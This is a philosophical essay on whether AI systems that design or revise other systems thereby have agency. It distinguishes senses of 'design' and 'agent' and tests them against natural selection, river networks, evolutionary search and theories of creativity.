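# Whether AI systems that design or revise other systems thereby have agency

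## What the question means and how to go about answering it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry begins by defining an agent, in very general terms, as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. Everyone accepts that people are agents, but philosophers disagree about whether animals, bacteria, companies or machines are too. The dispute over machines now has a practical side, because some AI systems do work that used to take an engineer. They write and deploy software, search for better algorithms, and change the code that trains other AI systems or the code they themselves run on. An engineer does this work in pursuit of goals, so it is natural to think that anything able to do it must have goals too. The question is whether the ability to design or revise other systems does make a system an agent, in the sense of something that acts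 in pursuit of goals.

### The argument, and the word it turns on

Written out, the thought is a short argument:

1. This system produces or revises designs.
2. Whatever produces or revises designs is an agent.
3. Therefore this system is an agent.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true and "designs" means the same thing in each. But Parsons (2016) notes in *The Philosophy of Design* that the Oxford English Dictionary lists 16 definitions of the verb alone, including a nearly obsolete one in which to design is simply to intend. Two senses matter for the argument.

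The weak sense of "design" covers any structure whose parts fit together to do something well, whatever produced it. Biologists need a word for such structures because wings and eyes are among them, and nobody planned them. Francisco Ayala's *Darwin's Greatest Discovery* (2007), subtitled "Design Without Designer", credits Darwin with explaining the adaptive features of organisms by natural processes. "Design-like output" is a clearer name for these structures because it implies nothing about their source.

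In the strong sense, designing means choosing a structure for a purpose that the chooser represents. An engineer who picks a steel truss because the bridge must carry lorries is designing in this sense, even if the bridge later falls down. Work on engineering often starts from this sense. Galle, in *Design as intentional action*, defines designing as the production of design representations. *Developing plans of use* draws on action theory, the branch of philosophy that studies actions, intentions and plans, and treats engineering design as the development of plans for using an artefact.

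The two senses can be separated even within one well-known theory, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works from its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, one assumes that it has parts with functions and that the parts work, which is how most people would predict a radio. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational holder of beliefs and desires, and works out what it ought to do. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) finds that Dennett describes the design stance in two ways, and splits it accordingly. The teleological design stance assumes that the thing has functional parts, but not that it had a designer. The intentional designer stance also assumes a designer with goals and beliefs, such as the developers of a chess computer or,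 for organisms, "Mother Nature", and makes the strongest assumptions of all the stances. So someone can describe a wing or a program by what its parts are for, and predict it well on that basis, without assuming anything about what made it.

In the weak sense of "design", the argument's first premise is easy to establish. If the new program sorts a list faster than the old one did, the system has produced a design-like output. But the second premise, that whatever produces such outputs is an agent, still needs proof, and natural selection is a difficult case for it. In the strong sense, the second premise is close to true by definition, because anything that represents a purpose and picks a structure to serve it is already acting in pursuit of a goal. The first premise then needs proof that this particular system designs in that sense, and a fast sorting program does not prove it. The argument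 looks better than it is when someone establishes the first premise in the weak sense and then relies on the second in the strong sense.

That slip is easy to make. Ralph and Wand (2009), in *A Proposal for a Formal Definition of the Design Concept*, define a design as a specification of an object, "manifested by some agent, intended to accomplish goals", which uses a set of primitive components and satisfies requirements and constraints. They add that a design effort is always intentional and that accidental discoveries do not count. Their definition makes the second premise true. Yet they also criticize earlier definitions for restricting design to humans, arguing that machines design things too. They cite a report of processors produced by genetic algorithms, which are programs that breed and select variants. A working processor is good evidence of design in the weak sense, but to meet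 their definition something must also have had the intention, and the obvious candidates are the people who set up the search.

### Three uses of "agent"

The word "agency" in the conclusion needs similar care, because engineers and philosophers use "agent" differently. When a software company announces an agent, it is usually describing how a program is built. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, collects several definitions of this kind. The AI company Anthropic applies the word to systems in which large language models direct their own processes and use of tools. LangChain, which makes software for building such systems, applies it to any system that uses a language model to decide an application's control flow, meaning which step the program runs next. Under LangChain's definition, a model that sorts customer emails into two queues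 might qualify. Bent would require more: a lasting and measurable effect on the environment, the pursuit of objectives through several planned steps, and some representation of the environment that persists between interactions. Bent calls the degree to which a system has features like these "agenticness", a term chosen to set aside the philosophical notion of agency. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 33 philosophy papers for software engineers, also keeps the engineering term separate from the philosophical one. A coding agent is an agent in the engineer's sense because of how its makers built it, which doesn't settle whether it has agency in the philosophical sense.

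Minimal agency is the least that something needs to count as an agent. It does not require language, reflection or consciousness. The philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues gave an influential account of it in 2009. On that account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, an agent is a unified entity, distinguishable from its environment, that does something by itself in accord with a goal or norm. A bacterium qualifies, but present machines do not, because the account also requires metabolic self-maintenance, the continual rebuilding that keeps a living thing alive. At a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers in May 2026, Barandiaran similarly suggested that current AI may be intelligence without agency, as Facal reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (2026). Other philosophers set a lower minimum, which some machines meet.

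Intentional agency is the kind found in ordinary human action. On the standard conception, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, agency is the ability to act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. If you switch on a light and unknowingly alert a burglar, alerting him counts as something you did only because you switched on the light on purpose. The standard theory adds that the right mental states, such as a belief and a desire, must cause the movement in the right way. Anyone who holds this theory has to ask whether a machine has such states. Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm University, told the same symposium that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and so are not agents in any meaningful sense.

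People also use "agent" very loosely for anything that causes a change, such as rain wearing away limestone. In that sense every AI system is an agent, so there is no point in asking whether designing or revising other systems gives it agency.

### Function and goal

A good deal of confusion over particular systems comes from assuming that a system with a function also has a goal. A function is what a part or device is for. The standard example is the heart, whose chief function, in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), is to pump blood through the arteries. On one account, pumping is the heart's function, and not just an effect, because it explains why hearts exist, since natural selection favoured creatures whose hearts pumped blood. *Function and Teleology* compares this to windscreen wipers, which the manufacturer put on the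 car because they can clear water. Neither the heart nor the wiper is an agent. If an artery is cut, the heart keeps pumping, which adds to the blood loss, and it has no other way to supply the tissues.

A goal is a state that a system aims for in many different situations and tries to maintain when something disturbs it. Dung gives roughly this account of the most basic form of goal-directedness in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. One example is the sponge larva described in *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025). It has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims toward light, dodges immediate threats and finds a suitable place on a coral reef to anchor. It adjusts its movements to what it meets on the way to the same end state.

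Many artefacts have a function but no goal. Dung points out that crediting a pocket calculator with the goal of giving correct answers doesn't improve anyone's predictions, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out. A program that writes other programs could in principle be like the calculator, so we can't conclude that it has the goal of writing good code just because that is its function.

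### Agency as a profile

Dung argues that agency is too varied for a single scale, so he describes a system by its position on five dimensions, which together make up its agency profile. For each dimension, the table gives his examples of things that barely qualify and the closest match among the seven capacities in a similar scheme by Chai and Railton. Reinforcement learning, which appears twice, is a method in which a system learns from rewards.

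| Dung's dimension | What it measures | Minimal examples | Nearest in Chai and Railton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking some states over others and acting on the preference | All living beings; a chess engine | Goal-directedness; expectation and decision-making for its higher form |
| Autonomy | Starting its own behaviour; learning about the world | All animals; a game-playing reinforcement learning agent | Autonomy; learning |
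| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's mediation | All animals; goal-directed robots | None of the seven |
| Planning | Long-term planning; a learned sensitivity to what is useful for later ends | Intelligent animals such as scrub jays; reinforcement learning agents | Planning and self-monitoring |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | Humans; perhaps intelligent animals | None of the seven |

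Each dimension runs from a minimal form to a much more demanding one. A chess engine has minimal goal-directedness because it helps to think of it as trying to capture the queen. A system scores high on goal-directedness if it represents how valuable different outcomes are and how its actions lead to them, then picks the action with the best expected result. These scores let us say that one system has more autonomy and another plans further ahead, without deciding which is "more" of an agent. We can say that one system has more agency overall only when it scores at least as high as the other on every dimension and higher on some.

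Even with the profile, there is still a yes-or-no question about whether a system is an agent. Dung holds that the other four dimensions presuppose a minimum of goal-directedness, so a system with none is not an agent. A robot that chose its movements at random, for example, could knock things over without any purpose. On his test, a system meets the minimum if talk of goals helps to predict, understand or control it. This is a low standard, and he thinks that sufficiently complex language models meet it, with accurate text prediction as their goal. Hattiangadi would reject this, because she holds that behaving like an agent is no evidence of having the states that make something an agent. She and Dung could agree about everything a language model can do and still disagree about whether the lowest score is enough to make it an agent.

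Chai and Railton, a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan, updated their scheme in July 2026. Their seven capacities are representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Like Dung, they picture each agent as a point in a space of many dimensions. They see little reason to deny that the sponge larva has some claim to being an agent, though one with a low profile across these dimensions, and they say the same of a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up. Dung counts learning as part of a high degree of autonomy, whereas Chai and Railton list it separately and define autonomy as the ability to exercise the other six capacities without outside control. They treat self-reflection and self-regulation by norms as marks of more sophisticated agents rather than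 as part of the basic seven. They regard the seven as a connected set that together lets a system pursue a goal over time, while for Dung a system could score high on planning and have no efficacy.

Chai and Railton write that, for now, humans mostly set the goals of AI systems, as when an engineer gives a coding or designing agent its task, though the systems are free to form sub-goals and carry out plans. They think this limits the degree of the systems' agency but does not rule it out. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, another speaker at the May 2026 symposium, gave more weight to where a system's goals come from. On the philosophical notion of agency he defended, an agent pursues its own ends, so a system whose goals come from outside is not an agent in that sense.

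### What hangs on the answer, and the order of judgement

Three practical matters depend on whether a system has agency: responsibility, moral status and prediction. On responsibility, Cheong and colleagues ask who is responsible for code that an agent wrote, and whether a developer who approves a large batch of such changes has meaningful control over them. Some philosophers would ground moral status, or whether a system matters for its own sake, in agency. Agency matters for prediction because closing off the route a system uses will normally stop it if it merely performs a function, but a system that pursues a goal may look for another route. These matters involve different parts of the profile. Prediction may need only goal-directedness and planning, while blame seems to require something closer to action for reasons. This is a good reason to follow the advice that the ethicist Dominic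 Martin gave at the symposium, in Facal's summary, to begin from the normative question at stake before asking what AI systems really are.

This report tests the criteria on five cases. The first is natural selection, which has produced wings and eyes by the survival of variants. The second is a river network, a set of branching channels that drains a whole basin and was cut by running water alone. The third is a self-compiling compiler, a program that can translate source code, including its own, into machine code. The fourth is an evolutionary program search, which generates variants of a program, scores them and builds on the better ones. The fifth is a language-model coding agent that rewrites another model's training code.

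Judging each case takes three steps: establishing what the output proves about its source, choosing which system to judge, and applying the criteria of agency one at a time. The choice of system has to come before the criteria because the same language model can get different scores depending on where one draws the system's boundary. On Dung's account, a bare model that only returns text has no efficacy, since a person has to act on what it writes. If the model has tools to edit and run files, and those tools count as part of the system, then the system has at least some efficacy.

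## What a well-designed output proves: natural selection and other processes without a mind

People inferred a mind from good design long before there were computers. William Paley, an English clergyman, gave the best-known version of the argument in *Natural Theology* (1802). He wrote that a stone found on a heath might, for all we know, have lain there forever. We couldn't suppose the same of a watch, because its wheels and springs fit together to tell the time and wouldn't do so if they were shaped or ordered differently. Paley concluded that the watch must have had a designer in the strong sense, and that eyes must have had one too, because their parts are also fitted to a use.

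Paley also imagined that the watch on the heath contained tools that build another watch just like it. He thought this should only increase our admiration for whoever made the first one. He argued that the first watch makes the second in roughly the way that a stream grinds corn, and nobody would say that the stream built the mill. So even Paley believed only that a well-designed thing must have an agent somewhere in its history, not that whatever produces it is an agent. This weaker claim is easy to accept for a compiler that compiles itself.

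Hume had attacked even the weaker claim more than twenty years earlier, in *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*. His sceptical character Philo says that order proves design only so far as experience has shown that order comes from design. We infer a builder from a house because we have seen people build houses. But we have also seen trees give order to the trees that grow from their seeds "without knowing the order", and Philo thinks such cases outnumber those that involve reason.

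Another of Philo's examples is about how much credit a maker deserves. Someone who admires a fine ship will think highly of the carpenter, but may then discover that he is a "stupid mechanic" who copied an art that others had improved over centuries of trial and error. The ship is as good as it looked, but most of the ingenuity came from earlier builders. There is the same doubt about how much credit a language model deserves for a good program when it has learned from a great deal of human-written code.

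Philo even sketches how order might arise without a mind. If blind forces keep rearranging matter, arrangements that can't sustain themselves fall apart. Those that last will look designed, because an animal whose parts did not suit each other would already have died. His opponent Cleanthes replies that this explains too little, since people could have survived with one eye and without camels or horses. Philo admits that the hypothesis is incomplete. One thing it lacks is a way to build on partial success, as the shipwrights did by using their minds to keep what worked. Under Philo's hypothesis, a defective form returns to disorder and the process starts again.

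### How selection accumulates improvements

Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) explained how nature, without a mind, could keep what works. As Darwin stressed, only a small number of those born can survive, so even a slight advantage matters. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced the theory to three principles: individuals in a population vary in body and behaviour; different variants survive and reproduce at different rates; and fitness is heritable, so parents that contribute more to the next generation tend to have offspring that do so too. Peter Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* reads a later version of Lewontin's summary, whose principles do not refer to a mind, as a conditional: if the principles hold of a trait, we may expect the trait to evolve.

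Suppose one individual in a thousand carries a variant that leaves 1% more offspring than the rest, and that offspring copy their parent. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. After about 1,400 generations, unless chance eliminates the variant early on, 999 individuals in a thousand carry it. New variations now arise among its carriers, so the next improvement builds on the last. Philo's shuffled matter had no such way of accumulating improvements. Darwin later wrote, in the autobiographical pages titled *My Religious Belief*, that Paley's argument had once seemed to him conclusive but "fails" now that we know of natural selection.

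In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins describes a short program he wrote to show how much difference accumulation makes. Its target is a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters including spaces. The 26 letters and a space can form 27^28 strings of that length, or about 1.2 × 10^40. A machine that typed a billion random strings a second would take, on average, more than 20 trillion times the age of the universe to produce the target.

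Dawkins's program also starts from a random string, but it then makes many copies with occasional random errors, picks the copy that most resembles the target, and copies that one. It reached the target in 43 generations. Noble and Noble (2017), in *Was the Watchmaker Blind?*, describe it as holding each correct letter constant, but the passage they quote from Dawkins has no such rule. A correct letter can still mutate, though a copy that loses one will usually not be picked.

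A few dozen generations is plausible if each generation has 1,000 copies and each character has a 5% chance of being replaced by a random symbol. The last letter is the hardest. When 27 letters are right, the wrong one must be corrected (a chance of 0.05/27, or about 1 in 540) while the others stay right (a chance of about 26%). Both happen in roughly one copy in 2,000, so this step takes two or three generations. Earlier steps are faster because there are more wrong letters to fix, and the whole run should average fewer than 30 generations.

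The program is a poor model of evolution in one important way, as Dawkins himself said. He fixed the target in advance, and the program scores every string by comparing it with that target. A string with half its letters right is useless as English, but it is selected because it is closer to the target than the other strings. Evolution has no distant target, and a variant spreads only if it helps its bearers survive or reproduce now. So the program shows that accumulation is powerful, but not that an eye can evolve through steps that are each useful.

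Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger looked for such a path in *A Pessimistic Estimate of the Time Required for an Eye to Evolve* (1994). They began with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent layer and a layer of dark pigment. In their sequence, the patch sinks into a cup, so that light from different directions falls on different cells. The opening narrows, as in a pinhole camera. Then part of the transparent filling becomes denser, forming a lens. They measured progress by how much spatial detail the structure could resolve, calculated from optics, and found that it improved throughout.

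To estimate the time, they divided the sequence into 1,829 changes of 1% in length or some other quantity, which compound to a factor of about 80 million (1.01^1829). They cautiously assumed that half of the variation in a trait was heritable, that individuals varied by only about 1% around the average, and that selection was weak, with an intensity of 0.01. Multiplying these (0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01) gives a change of 0.005% per generation. At that rate the whole sequence takes about 364,000 generations, which is less than half a million years for a small animal that breeds once a year.

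The model starts with light-sensitive cells already in place and leaves out the genes involved and the nerves needed to use a sharper image. It is also a calculation about a series of shapes that Nilsson and Pelger chose, not a simulation of an evolving population, though people have sometimes described it as one. But it does answer the objection to Dawkins's program. Nothing compares the structure with a finished eye at any stage, because a slightly sharper image is already useful to the animal that has it.

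### Order without selection

Some processes, such as the formation of a river network, produce efficient structures without selection among inherited variants. Water runs down the steepest slope, and where two trickles meet, the combined flow cuts a deeper channel, which draws in more water from the ground on either side. Over a whole basin, this produces a branching tree. Ignacio Rodríguez-Iturbe, Andrea Rinaldo and colleagues proposed in 1992 that real networks come close to minimising the total energy the water loses. In their model, the loss in a channel is proportional to its length times the square root of its flow. Two equal streams that share a channel therefore lose about 30% less energy than they would in separate channels of the same length (√2 against 2). An engineer trying to drain the basin with as little energy loss as possible might design a similar network.

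Soap films do something comparable. If you hold two glass plates apart with a few pins and dip them in soapy water, a film forms that connects the pins in a short network, with its walls meeting in threes at 120 degrees. Finding the shortest network for many points is a hard mathematical problem. Surface tension shrinks the film until no small change would reduce its area further, which produces a good network but maybe not the shortest one. Salt crystals get their regular lattice in a similar way, as ions settle into a low-energy arrangement.

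Regularity can be even weaker evidence than these examples suggest. Geologists had long noticed that the numbers and lengths of streams in a network follow fairly constant ratios, known as Horton's laws, and some took these as a clue to how rivers form. In 1993 James Kirchner showed that almost any branching network, including one generated at random, would fit these laws.

Hearts and river networks both do something well, but only the heart has a function. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, repeats a standard comparison between the heart and the sun. We can say that a heart is for pumping blood and that its beating sound is an accident. The sun makes life possible by warming the planets, but it isn't for that or anything else. The difference comes from history. Pumping is the heart's selected-effect function, meaning that hearts are for pumping because earlier hearts were kept for doing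 it.

A river channel has no history of this kind. It drains its valley, but it isn't there because earlier channels drained valleys well and left copies of themselves. The closest parallel is that a deep gully takes water from its shallower neighbours and outlasts them, but it passes nothing on to rivers that form elsewhere. If we found drainage pipes with the same layout as a river, we could ask what each pipe was for and whether it was faulty, whereas it makes no sense to call a tributary faulty.

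### Whether selecting for something takes a mind

Dennett held that natural selection produces real design, not just things that look designed. In a passage that Veit quotes, he calls the living world "utterly saturated with design, with purpose, with reasons". On this view, a bird's wing has its shape for a reason that an engineer can work out, although no one had that reason in mind while wings were evolving. Accepting design without a designer requires giving up the idea that a purpose must be someone's purpose, and not everyone is willing to do that.

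In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that selecting *for* a trait requires a mind. Frogs snap at flies, and they also snap at small dark moving specks. In the ponds where frogs evolved, the specks were flies, so selection for catching flies and selection for catching specks fit exactly the same history of survival. A breeder could settle which trait was selected for by having one of them in mind, but natural selection has no mind, and Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also denied that there are general laws of selection that could settle it instead. They concluded that there is no fact about which of two linked traits natural selection selects for, and so the theory can't explain why creatures have the traits they have.

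If they were right, selected-effect functions would need a mind, but a children's toy that the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober described in 1984 suggests otherwise. The toy is a tube containing balls of different sizes and several discs, with smaller holes in each lower disc. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls, which are also the green ones, reach the bottom. The toy therefore selects green balls, but it selects *for* smallness, because the balls got through by being small and their colour made no difference. A small ball of another colour would have got through too, whether or not anyone thought about it. Ned Block and Philip Kitcher made essentially the same reply in a 2010 review of the book, arguing that what a trait is selected for depends on what it causes, and that the difference between one cause and another doesn't depend on a mind.

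I find the reply convincing for hearts, whose sound does nothing to keep anyone alive.

It is less decisive for the frog, because flies fed it but specks triggered its tongue, and philosophers still disagree about whether its detector is for flies or specks. Some functions are therefore somewhat vague, but that is a much smaller problem than having no function at all.

### Treating natural selection as the agent

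Someone who wants to keep the premise that whatever produces designs is an agent could also say that natural selection is an agent. This is easy to say because people already speak of nature "choosing" the best variants. Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at the theory independently, disliked the phrase "natural selection" for this reason. Nautilus' *Why Natural Selection Became Darwin's Fittest Metaphor* recounts that Darwin kept it over his objections. In a passage that the website Psychoanalysis and Psychotherapy reproduces, Darwin defended the phrase by noting that chemists speak of "elective affinities" without believing that an acid elects anything. By "Nature" he meant only "the aggregate action and product of many natural laws".

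Biologists still often use the language of agents, and the philosopher Samir Okasha asked when they are justified in doing so. According to Wilson's review of Okasha's 2018 book, both titled *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha distinguishes two practices. One treats the products of evolution as agents, as when a biologist says that a cactus grows spines to keep herbivores away. The other treats the process of selection as an agent, often called Mother Nature. Okasha thinks the first is often justified and the second tends to cause confusion.

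Okasha accepts talk of organisms as agents because they usually have what he calls unity of purpose. A cactus's spines, roots and waxy skin all evolved because they contributed to one goal, the fitness of the cactus, so it makes sense to ask what would serve that goal best. This unity fails in some plants, where genes in the mitochondria make the plant male-sterile, which helps those genes to spread. Okasha says that we can treat sterility as a goal of the genes but not of the plant. Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees, and that human agents have plenty of conflicting aims too. Even when an organism has unity of purpose, this is agency in an extended sense, since nobody supposes that a cactus reasons.

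The biologist Andy Gardner defends agent talk more strongly than Okasha does. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, argues that the concept is justified by the testable predictions it produces. To ask what the best version of a trait would be, a biologist has to say best for whom and for what. But Gardner's agents are organisms, and sometimes genes or groups of clones, so his argument does not support treating the process of selection as an agent. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees with Okasha that doing so is probably more harmful than useful, because it has often led people to think of selection as aiming at something. Veit also notes that Hannah Rubin has defended the practice.

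If natural selection were an agent, its obvious goal would be to increase fitness. Okasha's view, in Wilson's summary, is that no theorem guarantees that selection maximises fitness in general. It can fail to do so when competition runs in a circle, as it does among male side-blotched lizards in California. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported in 1996 that these males come in three types. Orange-throated males beat blue-throated ones by holding large territories and taking their mates. Yellow-throated males beat orange ones by looking like females and sneaking matings on their territories. Blue-throated males beat yellow ones by guarding their mates closely.

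In a simplified version, let o, b and y be the shares of the three types in the population, and let s be the size of the advantage that the winner has in each pairing. The fitness of each type is then:

- orange: 1 + s(b − y)
- yellow: 1 + s(o − b)
- blue: 1 + s(y − o)

When nearly all the males are blue, orange does best and spreads. Once orange is common, yellow does best and spreads, and then blue does again. The population's average fitness is the sum of each type's fitness multiplied by its share. All the terms in s cancel, so the average is exactly 1 whatever the shares are. Selection can therefore go on forever in this population without raising average fitness. If we read the results of selection as choices, the preferences are orange over blue, yellow over orange and blue over yellow, which breaks the rule that a rational chooser's preferences must not run in a circle.

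We can always describe selection as a chooser if we let its preferences change with the population. Favouring orange only when blue is common is no more irrational than wanting an umbrella only when it rains. But we then have to work out from the lizards' fitness what Mother Nature will prefer next, so describing selection this way doesn't help us predict anything that we couldn't already predict with the three formulas. There is also no state of the population that she can be said to be trying to reach, although each lizard can still be treated as an agent that is trying to leave offspring.

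### Whether evolution learns or has purposes

In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry make a more careful case for giving evolution some of the abilities of a mind. They argue that evolution's likeness to learning is more than a figure of speech. Part of the likeness is exact, because simple selection follows the same equation as Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. Under selection, a variant's new share of the population is its old share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. In Bayes's rule, a hypothesis's new probability is its old probability times how well it predicted the evidence, divided by the average for all the hypotheses.

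They also make a more surprising claim about the networks in which genes switch one another on and off. When selection repeatedly favours two traits together, it also favours changes to the network that make those traits develop together. This resembles a simple rule for training neural networks, which strengthens the connection between units that are active at the same time. A population can therefore store information about past environments, and later mutations will tend to produce combinations of traits that have worked before. If new environments resemble the old ones in structure, the population will adapt to them faster than blind variation would allow. All the information comes from the past, even though the result can look like foresight.

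This corrects the picture of evolution as nothing but random tinkering, but it doesn't make evolution an agent. A spam filter can use Bayes's rule to update its estimates, and that doesn't show that the filter wants anything. The mathematics shows that a population's make-up comes to reflect its past. On some accounts that is one ingredient of agency, but it is compatible with having no goal.

Noble and Noble go further and say that evolution is partly purposive. They agree with Dawkins that it has no long-term goal, and they reject intelligent design. They attribute purpose to organisms and populations, which they think can partly direct their own evolution. Their main example is the immune system. When an unfamiliar invader arrives, certain immune cells start to mutate the genes for their antibodies about a million times faster than normal. The individual mutations are random, but the cells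 confine them to a small stretch of DNA. Cells whose antibodies fit the invader multiply, and the others die. Noble and Noble also cite an experiment in which bacteria that had lost the genes for their flagella, the whip-like tails they swim with, regained the ability to swim within four days, after two mutations repurposed a regulator of nitrogen uptake.

Most biologists would accept these facts but describe them differently. Ordinary selection built the immune system's mechanism, as Noble and Noble themselves say, and the bacteria recovered through random mutation followed by selection. Whether the word "goal" is justified depends on how it is defined, and they define it broadly, as the situation towards which an agent's action leads. Even if they are right, the agents are the organisms, and selection is still a process that happens to them. Their case also rests on how the immune system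 detects an invader, directs mutation to the right place and tests the results, because they could not have made it from how well the finished antibody fits.

### What a design-like output is evidence for

An observation supports one explanation over another to the extent that the first explanation makes it more likely. Dawkins's numbers illustrate why a working eye or a fast sorting program is overwhelming evidence against a single lucky draw. Such an output is also good evidence that something in its history favoured better versions over worse ones, such as an engineer, a long process of selection, or a physical force that pulls towards low energy. If its parts have selected-effect functions, we can rule out a physical force on its own. But the output's quality does little to show whether it came from an engineer or from selection, because either could have produced it.

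A design's faults are sometimes better evidence of how it was made than its strengths. In a giraffe, the nerve to the voice box runs from the brain down the neck into the chest, loops round a large artery near the heart and comes back up. The route was short in the giraffe's fish-like ancestors, and selection could only lengthen the nerve little by little as necks grew. An engineer could have moved it to the other side of the artery in a single step. Such detours therefore suggest a process that cannot plan, while discarding a working part and rebuilding around something better suggests one that can. Neither is conclusive, because engineers leave detours in old software for fear of breaking it, and a blind search that makes large random changes will occasionally produce a rebuilt design.

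A well-designed output doesn't show whether anything represented the purpose it serves, or what did. Pigeon breeders produced the fantail, with its great spread of tail feathers, by letting the birds with the fullest tails breed. The birds varied, inherited traits and reproduced at different rates, just as wild pigeons do. An agent was involved, because a person wanted a certain kind of tail, but examining the tail would not reveal that. In an evolutionary program search, people with a purpose likewise wrote the evaluator, the procedure that scores the variants, so there is certainly an agent in the history of the programs the search finds. To know whether the search is an agent too, we have to look at how it works.

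## Whether creating something requires an agent

Someone who accepts that natural selection made wings without being an agent can still defend the inference from design to agency by limiting it to things that are created. On this view, an oyster merely produces a pearl while a jeweller creates a brooch, and only an agent can create. An AI system that really creates things would therefore have to be an agent.

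Philosophers have discussed this mostly as a question about creativity. On the usual view, a creative product must be original, at least to its maker, and valuable in some way. Many philosophers add that it must come from the right kind of process, by which they usually mean an intentional one.

### Gaut's account of flair

Berys Gaut, a philosopher at the University of St Andrews, developed the best-known version of this extra condition, which he calls "flair". Helliwell (2026) explains in *Can AI Create with Flair?* that Gaut defines it by ruling out certain cases. If you knock over some paints in a studio and they happen to make a beautiful and original picture on a canvas, Gaut says you weren't creative, because the picture was pure luck. He also excludes Charles Goodyear's discovery of how to vulcanise rubber, which came from mixing raw rubber with one available material after another.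 Gaut regards this as a mechanical search that showed no understanding or skill. Someone who fills in a painting-by-numbers kit is excluded because they follow exact rules and have nothing left to judge. A chimpanzee may produce an attractive painting only because a trainer takes the painting away before the animal spoils it, in which case the chimpanzee never evaluated its own work.

Flair therefore has four parts: a purpose, some understanding or skill, judgement in applying any rules, and evaluation of the work along the way. The Swiss engineer Georges de Mestral had all four when he invented Velcro. Currie and Turner (2023) recount in *Creativity Without Agency* that he became fascinated in 1941 by the burrs that clung to his trousers and his dog, and spent roughly eight years making a synthetic version. He switched from cotton to nylon because cotton wore out too quickly.

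Gaut thinks that only agents can be creative. An oyster can make a new pearl, a tree can grow an elegant canopy of leaves, and movements of the earth's crust can form a unique diamond. None of these is an agent, so he denies that any of them is creative.

Helliwell points out that Goodyear is an awkward example because he knew what he was looking for. Even a mechanical search needs some way of recognising success. An evolutionary program search likewise changes programs blindly and relies on its evaluator to pick out the good ones. It is unclear from Gaut's conditions whether that is enough for understanding or skill.

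### The argument from praise

Gaut's examples show that we hesitate to call accidents creative, but they don't explain why. In 2018, the philosophers Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes argued that to call someone creative is to praise them, and that praise is appropriate only for those who are responsible for what they did. They concluded that only agents can be creative, since only agents are responsible for anything. They also appealed to ordinary speech. If someone said "This sunset is creative", we would think they were talking nonsense, and when people have to defend calling something creative, they typically describe how it was made.

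*Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, a popular essay by Stokes and Paul (2021), presents a set of striking images as the work of an up-and-coming artist, then reveals that a computer program made them. They expect readers to still find the images lovely or evocative, but to become reluctant to call the program creative. If they are right, the judgement about creativity depends on something other than the images, which haven't changed.

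The argument's step from approval to praise for a responsible person is doubtful. We can call a racehorse magnificent or a soil rich without giving either any credit. Calling a person "creative" does normally give them credit, but that may be because we like to credit people for being creative rather than because deserving credit is part of what creativity is.

Even if the argument works, it requires much more of a creator than pursuing a goal. Nobody would hold the sponge larva responsible for where it settles, even if it is a simple agent. On Paul and Stokes's view, then, a system could be an agent in the minimal sense and still be unable to create anything.

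### Creativity without an agent

Currie and Turner think that evolution is creative although it is not an agent. Their main example is the ceratopsids, the group of horned dinosaurs that includes *Triceratops*, whose skulls carry a remarkable variety of horns and frills. They set out the argument against calling evolution creative in five steps:

1. The products of creative processes have a special value.
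2. Only an intentional process can be creative.
3. Evolution is not an intentional process.
4. So evolution is not creative (from 2 and 3).
5. So whatever value the products of evolution have, it is not creative value (from 1 and 4).

Step 5 follows only if step 1 means that nothing else has this special value. Currie and Turner concentrate on step 2, which they reject for two reasons.

One reason to think that creating something doesn't require an agent is that evolution does most of what creative people do. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring a space of possible solutions, and changing the space itself. Currie and Turner find all three in evolution. Sexual reproduction makes new combinations of genes. Selection explores a landscape of possible bodies, whose peaks are the fittest ones. The evolution of many-celled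 organisms changed what was possible, because a single cell can only grow so large, and cells that live together can specialise.

They then propose a substitute for Gaut's flair, which a process has if it works in Boden's ways, is sensitive to its context, is spontaneous, and prompts people to ask how it produced its results. By "spontaneous" they mean roughly that the results are hard to predict. They agree that evolution has no understanding or goal and deserves no praise. But they deny that creativity itself depends on understanding and goals, which they regard as the means by which creatures like us come to be creative. Gaut himself says something similar about imagination, which he thinks people often use to be creative but don't strictly need.

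Their other reason is more radical. They suggest starting with products, and calling a process creative if it results in things worth engaging with aesthetically. A ceratopsid skull in a museum is such a thing, so on this view the process that made it was creative.

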